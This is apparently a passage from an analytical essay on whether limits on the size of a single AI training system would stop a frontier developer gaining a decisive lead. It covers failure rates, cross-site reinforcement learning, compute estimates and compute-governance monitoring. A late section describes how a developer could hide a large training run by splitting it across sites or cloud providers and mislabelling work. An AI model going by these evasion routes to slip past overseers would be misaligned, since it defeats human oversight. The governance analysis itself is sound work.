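| Servers | One expert per token, standard | One expert per token, improved | Four experts per token, standard | Four experts per token, improved |
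|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4 | | 37.2 | |
| 4 | 26.8 | 21.7 | 47.6 | 37.0 |
| 8 | 29.9 | 19.6 | 73.8 | 44.1 |
| 16 | 44.5 | 19.4 | 129.9 | 45.5 |

The standard exchange fixes the size of each message in advance, so it must leave room for the case where every token selects the same expert, and most of what it sends is padding. Meta's version sends only the real data, which makes 16 servers up to six times as fast when the batch size is 256. But 16 servers are still not much faster than 8, and with four experts per token and a batch size of 128, adding servers beyond four slows decoding.

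Better chips have raised the top speed only slowly. *Inference economics of language models* estimates that the maximum for Llama 3 70B rose over three successive generations of Nvidia chips, from 105 tokens per second on the V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100. Speculative decoding helps more. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and discards everything after the first one it rejects. The output has the same probability distribution as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model accepts 80% of the proposals, this method roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token.

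These limits apply to any single chain of reasoning. At 120 tokens per second, the example rack needs 2.3 hours to generate a million tokens. A second rack could make another attempt at the same problem, but it could not speed up the first attempt.

### Separate copies on separate sites

Once a request reaches a copy, that copy does not need to communicate with any other. The text uses very little bandwidth. At four bytes per token, the example rack's entire output for 500 users is about one megabit per second. A distant site adds tens of milliseconds to each response, which matters little for answers that take seconds or minutes.

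A hardware failure also stops only the copy of the model running on that hardware. At Epoch AI's rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, a copy on 72 GPUs stops about once a month, no matter how many other copies the company runs. Total inference capacity can therefore grow across as many sites as a company can build and power.

### How reinforcement learning uses many copies

In reinforcement learning, copies of the model generate several attempts at each problem, and a program or another model scores them. A trainer then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the copies load the new weights.

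In the tests in *EfficientRollout* (2026), generating the attempts took nearly 70% of the time on average, because the copies write one token at a time while the trainer can process whole attempts at once. If a developer divided its chips in the same proportion, only about three in ten would have to train in step. A trainer with 600,000 GPUs, the size at which failures start to cancel the benefit of adding more, could then be part of a system with two million. The proportion varies with the task and the length of the attempts.

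The trainer still works best in one place. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) points out that a 32-billion-parameter model has 128 GB of gradients at four bytes per parameter, so synchronizing four trainers moves hundreds of gigabytes per round. The model copies that generate attempts can be elsewhere as long as they receive new weights in time.

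### The traffic from trainer to copies

The attempts are small compared with the weights. A full update of a 671-billion-parameter model, the size of DeepSeek-V3, is 1,342 GB at two bytes per parameter and would take 18 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

Most of that data would be identical to what the copies already have. The trainer stores each parameter as a 32-bit number, but the copies use 16-bit numbers, and reinforcement learning changes the parameters so little at each step that most changes disappear in rounding. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that an update to a 30-billion-parameter model changed over 99% of the 32-bit numbers but only about 0.6% of the 16-bit ones.

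The trainer can therefore send just the new values and their positions. For the 671-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues assume that 0.77% of the parameters change, with two bytes for each value and four for its position:

671 billion × 0.0077 × 6 bytes = 31 GB

At 10 gigabits per second, this takes 25 seconds. The copies end up with exactly the same weights as after a full update. In a test with a 106-billion-parameter model on 128 H100s, half for training and half for generating attempts, the method cut the transfer time over a slow network from 45.6 seconds to 2.3.

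The same calculation for the 72-trillion-parameter model in the 10-gigawatt design gives 3.3 TB per update. If the trainer sent an update every five minutes, each receiving site would need an average of 89 gigabits per second. Synchronous training across the same sites would need 6 petabits per second, or 67,000 times as much.

### Systems that have worked across sites

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system for a programming model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The trainer uploaded the changes to cloud storage after every step. Inference clusters in the US and Europe downloaded them and rebuilt the weights, with no direct connection to the training cluster. The run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. The CPUs ran the simulated software projects in which the model practiced. Training continued when inference or the simulated projects failed, sometimes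 completely.

Cursor says each update is "a handful of gigabytes". At the rate Hu and colleagues assume, it would be about 48 GB. Compression explains part of the difference, and lower precision may explain much of the rest. Cursor used 4-bit numbers for part of the model, and Hu and colleagues found that even with 8-bit numbers, only 0.07% of the values changed per update.

*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how much distance slows training, using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Sending a full update of the 8-billion-parameter model would take 128 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, while generating a round of attempts takes 45 seconds. Sending only the changes made the updates 79 times smaller, and the system came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single data center. It also produced 21–59% more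 tokens per dollar, because the developers could rent ordinary GPUs from several providers without paying for a fast network.

Ruan and colleagues write that the Composer 2 run used several regions because no single region could host it. Cursor's own report instead cites availability and the ability to scale each part separately, so the run is weak evidence that developers' systems are already too large for a single site.

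Each site needs to receive the weights only once. In a *TensorHub* (2026) test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the first copy in a second data center waited 2.5 seconds for new weights. The other copies there got them from the first one over the local network in 0.45 seconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a similar relay over the public internet. Independent participants generated the attempts, and separate machines checked the attempts for tampering. The participants kept generating while new weights were on their way.

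### Learning from outdated weights

Working this way keeps all the chips busy, but the model is trained on attempts by its older versions. An attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 17 minutes at 100 tokens per second. If the trainer updates the weights every five minutes, the model is at least three versions newer when the attempt finishes. The attempt shows what worked for the old version, but the current version might no longer produce anything similar.

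*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the mismatch between training and inference and found that it grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. The usual corrections leave some error, which affects the next update.

How much this harms the model depends on the training algorithm. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), making 16 updates from each batch of attempts instead of 4 lowered the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model with every algorithm tested. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a longer delay, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model went 128 updates before the copies received new weights. A standard algorithm reached 39.0% accuracy, or 40.7% with a common correction. The paper's new algorithm reached 46.4%, about the same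 as with a delay of eight updates.

Even much older attempts contain useful information. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reused attempts for 1,024 updates of a 7-billion-parameter model. The algorithm's usual safeguard against large changes blocked much of the learning. Loosening it helped at first, but training later collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to updates that penalize text the current model has already become less likely to produce. These experiments all used small models, so they don't show how much delay is workable when training a frontier model.

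Developers of larger models have been cautious. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a system that discards any attempt more than one update old. Cursor loads new weights while an attempt is still in progress, so the attempt's later tokens come from a newer version of the model. The copy's cache still contains results from the old weights. The Motif system keeps that cache, while the system in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears it. Clearing the cache avoids mixing results from different versions, but the copy must then process the context again.

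Distance adds little to these delays, since a 25-second transfer is short compared with a 17-minute attempt. The length of the attempts is a bigger constraint, and it would remain even with unlimited chips. If every update had to wait for a new 17-minute attempt, 1,000 updates would take nearly 12 days. More copies would provide more attempts for each update, but the run would finish sooner only if each copy generated text faster or the trainer used older attempts.

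## Whether a limit on one system limits a whole project

Limits on the size of one AI system could help rival projects keep up with the leader, because the leader could not simply build a far bigger system than everyone else. But they would prevent a decisive lead, meaning one that rivals can no longer close, only if four premises hold:

1. One system has a maximum size, or its cost rises steeply with size.
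2. A decisive lead requires a larger single system than rivals have.
3. Compute outside that system adds little.
4. The leader reaches the limit early enough for rivals to catch up.

### How close the largest projects are to the limit

Hardware failures are the first serious limit on the size of a single synchronous job. Even with Meta's fault-tolerant method, adding GPUs stops helping once the job has 600,000 to 1 million of them.

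Kryś and colleagues doubt that limits at individual sites will hold back the leading companies. They expect these companies to get around energy constraints by training across several sites, which would let them keep growing and reinforce their dominance. NVIDIA's two-site test lost only 4% of its speed, which supports their view on power. Failures remain a problem when training uses several sites, but infrequent synchronization reduces it. The first premise is therefore easier to defend as a claim about rising costs than about a fixed ceiling.

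Until recently, no developer had enough chips for the limit to matter much. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five leading developers used for all purposes at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Where the chips were |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented from several cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | Part of Google's fleet |
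| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | About 40% at New Carlisle |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly part of Meta's fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | About 90% at two sites in Memphis |

600,000 GPUs like those at Colossus 2 amount to roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's whole fleet was only slightly larger than that, but it has grown a lot since. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their computing power during the year, which would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents. One synchronous job could not make good use of that many, but OpenAI has little reason to run one that large.

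### Whether a lead requires the largest system

More compute generally produces better models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, and that some innovations, such as the Transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. However, the article mainly compares companies' total compute, which they can spread over many jobs.

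Recent models suggest that leading developers use much less than the largest system they could build. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so at 30% utilization, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have performed 10^26 FLOP in a little over three days. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI attributed the smaller run partly to market pressure and expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The largest runs may therefore become more important again, and Anthropic's strongest models may already have taken more than 10^26 FLOP.

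Better algorithms also improve models without requiring larger systems. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60–80% of overall progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and data. Developers find better algorithms partly by running many experiments, most of them much smaller than a final training run.

The same applies to an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds smarter AI, which builds still smarter AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement each gain in intelligence makes possible. Thousands of separate copies of a model could do the research needed to build smarter AI without synchronizing their work. A project could therefore gain a decisive lead by having more or better AI researchers, even if its largest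 training run were no bigger than a rival's.

### What companies do with the rest of their compute

Final training runs account for a small part of what companies spend on R&D compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before going public.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
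|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training cost comes from a single video model. The table measures spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

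These shares give a rough idea of when the limit on one system could affect a final training run. A three-month run that used a tenth of a year's R&D compute would occupy 40% of the R&D chips while it ran. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users, so the run would need a fifth of its fleet, or about 350,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. With four times as many chips, a fifth would be 1.4 million, close to the size at which failures cancel the benefit of more GPUs. If OpenAI still divides its compute this way, the limit could start to matter for its largest runs about now, but the other four-fifths of its fleet would be unaffected.

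Anthropic uses an even larger share for R&D. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers.

Compute used to serve customers also contributes to a lead, because the revenue pays for more chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed several large compute contracts soon after.

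A large site can also be more useful for many jobs than for one. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. A developer can use that capacity to test many designs at a substantial scale before committing to a final run.

### How much parallel experiments add

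If returns to parallel experiments fell quickly enough, this extra compute would add little. The available estimates of how quickly they fall are assumptions in models of AI progress, and no experiment has measured the rate directly.

One comes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes it, software progress in this model is proportional to

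labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If labor stays the same, doubling R&D compute speeds up progress by 37%, and ten times the compute makes it 2.8 times as fast. A rival with equal labor but a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore progress 35% as fast. Its disadvantage in speed would be much smaller than its disadvantage in compute, but it would still fall further behind.

If labor and compute both increase tenfold, the formula gives ten times the progress. This is possible only if the larger group avoids duplicating work, unless the labor term already includes a penalty for duplication.

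*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses such a penalty, which grows with the size of the workforce. When an AI company expands from 800 to 4,000 workers, output grows roughly as the number of workers to the power of 0.7, so five times the workers produce about three times as much. From 4,000 to 200,000 workers, the exponent drops to 0.3, so 50 times the workers also produce only about three times as much. These figures for workers cannot be applied directly to experiments, but they illustrate how much of the leader's advantage could disappear as research teams grow.

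*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes the most detailed case that returns could fall this far. Doubling the machines in a factory can double its output, but a second research team adds little if it makes the same discovery as the first. The number of researchers who can usefully work at once is also limited, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results.

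Progress then depends on how quickly better tools and methods raise that limit. Trammell distinguishes three cases for a company that has automated its research:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the amount of research effort, progress accelerates as conventional models predict.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology as a whole, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
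- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

The third case would help rivals most, because a leader with far more AI researchers could not put many of them to good use. But Trammell also mentions ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers, such as making each one more intelligent. He thinks AI systems may be easier to coordinate than people. He also writes that researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit rises. They could test this by giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much faster the larger groups make progress.

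Some indirect evidence suggests that R&D compute remains valuable at current sizes. The evaluator METR estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's R&D. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half if the company also expanded its R&D compute in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. His calculation depends on that assumption, but it is consistent with companies using most of their R&D compute outside final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if it added little. The claim that compute outside the largest system adds little is therefore the weakest of the four premises today, although it could become more accurate once companies have millions of AI researchers.

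### Whether rivals would have time to catch up

Suppose the leading company could no longer expand its largest system, and a rival's was one-tenth the size. If the rival's system grew fourfold a year, it would catch up in about 20 months. Power shortages can cause delays of that length, as at Meta's Hyperion site. The leader usually needs sites of record size first, so it may suffer such delays more than companies whose systems still fit in existing sites.

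However, the leader can rent capacity, even from a rival, instead of waiting for its own site. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Both belong to SpaceX, whose AI division competes with Anthropic.

Smaller companies can also catch up by using compute more efficiently. Epoch AI considers three ways a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could do this: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). Large companies can also invent and copy, and they have more compute to test ideas, so only distillation clearly favors the smaller company. Epoch AI estimates that distillation might reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold.

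Copying can still be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI expects most frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year.

Newer methods also let smaller systems match older large ones. In the LessWrong thread, Nesov guesses that methods developed in 2026 made compute about three times as effective. With them, a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0, which he thinks took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, would need about 10^26 FLOP. But the leading developer can use the same methods to build a better model.

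If AI comes to do most AI research, even a lead of a few months could be hard to close. The company with the best models and the most chips could speed up its research more than its rivals could, and so widen its lead even if the ratio of its compute to theirs stayed the same. If a limit on system size took two years to help those rivals, the help might come too late for them to catch up.

Anthropic has so far been catching up with OpenAI in compute spending without OpenAI reaching any such limit. Anthropic's cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's in 2025. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. It estimates that OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth explains the narrowing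 gap better than any technical obstacle at OpenAI.

The supply of chips may eventually slow the leading AI companies more than limits on the size of a single system do. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two leaders start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than chip production. But they would also have most of the world's chips, leaving few for rivals trying to catch up.

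### Why large systems can favor the largest companies

Much of the engineering work for large systems costs about the same no matter how many chips use the result. Software that makes compute 5% more effective is worth $2 billion a year to a company that spends $40 billion a year on compute, but only $200 million to one that spends $4 billion. The larger company can afford to develop fault-tolerant training or long-distance networks that would not pay off for the smaller one. If it learns to train across sites first, it can combine power from several locations before its rivals can, and its lead may grow.

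That advantage will last only as long as others cannot buy or copy the technology. Meta has published its fault-tolerant method, and NVIDIA includes support for training across sites in its standard library. Kryś and colleagues point out that large cloud companies can also quickly adopt any useful method that smaller groups develop for training over the internet, and that they have far more chips to use it on.

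### One place or one owner

Limits on the size of a site can spread a project's chips over many places without dividing control of them among more companies. Of the five developers in the table, SpaceXAI had the most geographically concentrated compute but the least compute in total. OpenAI had the most compute and rented it from several cloud companies.

Ownership has become more concentrated as the number of large sites has grown. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s (Epoch AI). However, companies often use chips that others own. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used. Google DeepMind used less than a third as much compute as Google owned, because Google also rents chips to other companies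 and uses them for its own products.

These differences affect how outsiders can detect large training runs. They can find large sites from satellite images and power records. By September 2026, Epoch AI had used such evidence to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. Records from the five largest owners would cover considerably more of that compute, including chips at sites too small to stand out.

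Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of AI compute, think governments will still be able to track the largest training runs if they are spread across sites. They told the AI news site Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for frontier training, even if they combine several sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that governments could follow these companies' chip purchases, and that cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The construction needed to connect distant sites with fiber would also be easy to notice.

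This is convincing for runs that need gigawatts, but less so for runs the size of recent Claude models. At 30% utilization, 39,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. If they were as efficient as the chips at Colossus 2, they would need about 33 megawatts of IT power. Split across ten sites, each would need just over 3 megawatts, far too little to stand out in satellite images. backslashN therefore considers Anthropic's figure bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replies that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute dangerous capabilities require, which could be more than 10^26 FLOP.

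A developer could also split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees its full size. Kryś and colleagues warn that training methods that rarely synchronize make this easier, because the network traffic between sites becomes less regular and harder to recognize. Participants in the INTELLECT-1 run synchronized only once every 38 minutes. Cloud companies would have to share information about their customers to detect such a run. Reinforcement learning makes detection even harder because it needs little traffic between sites.

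Oversight of whole companies would avoid some of these problems. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies record what every job uses their chips for and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to check. Such records would cover a training run wherever its chips were. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Companies might still hide work by using outside compute or by labeling research on more capable models as something else. Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how it allocates its compute.

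OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits on the models themselves. Companies would agree not to reduce a model's prediction error in initial training below a certain level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would apply whether a training run used one site or twenty, and companies could not get around it with more efficient algorithms. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that this error does not reflect what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. Outsiders also cannot measure the error without the company's cooperation.
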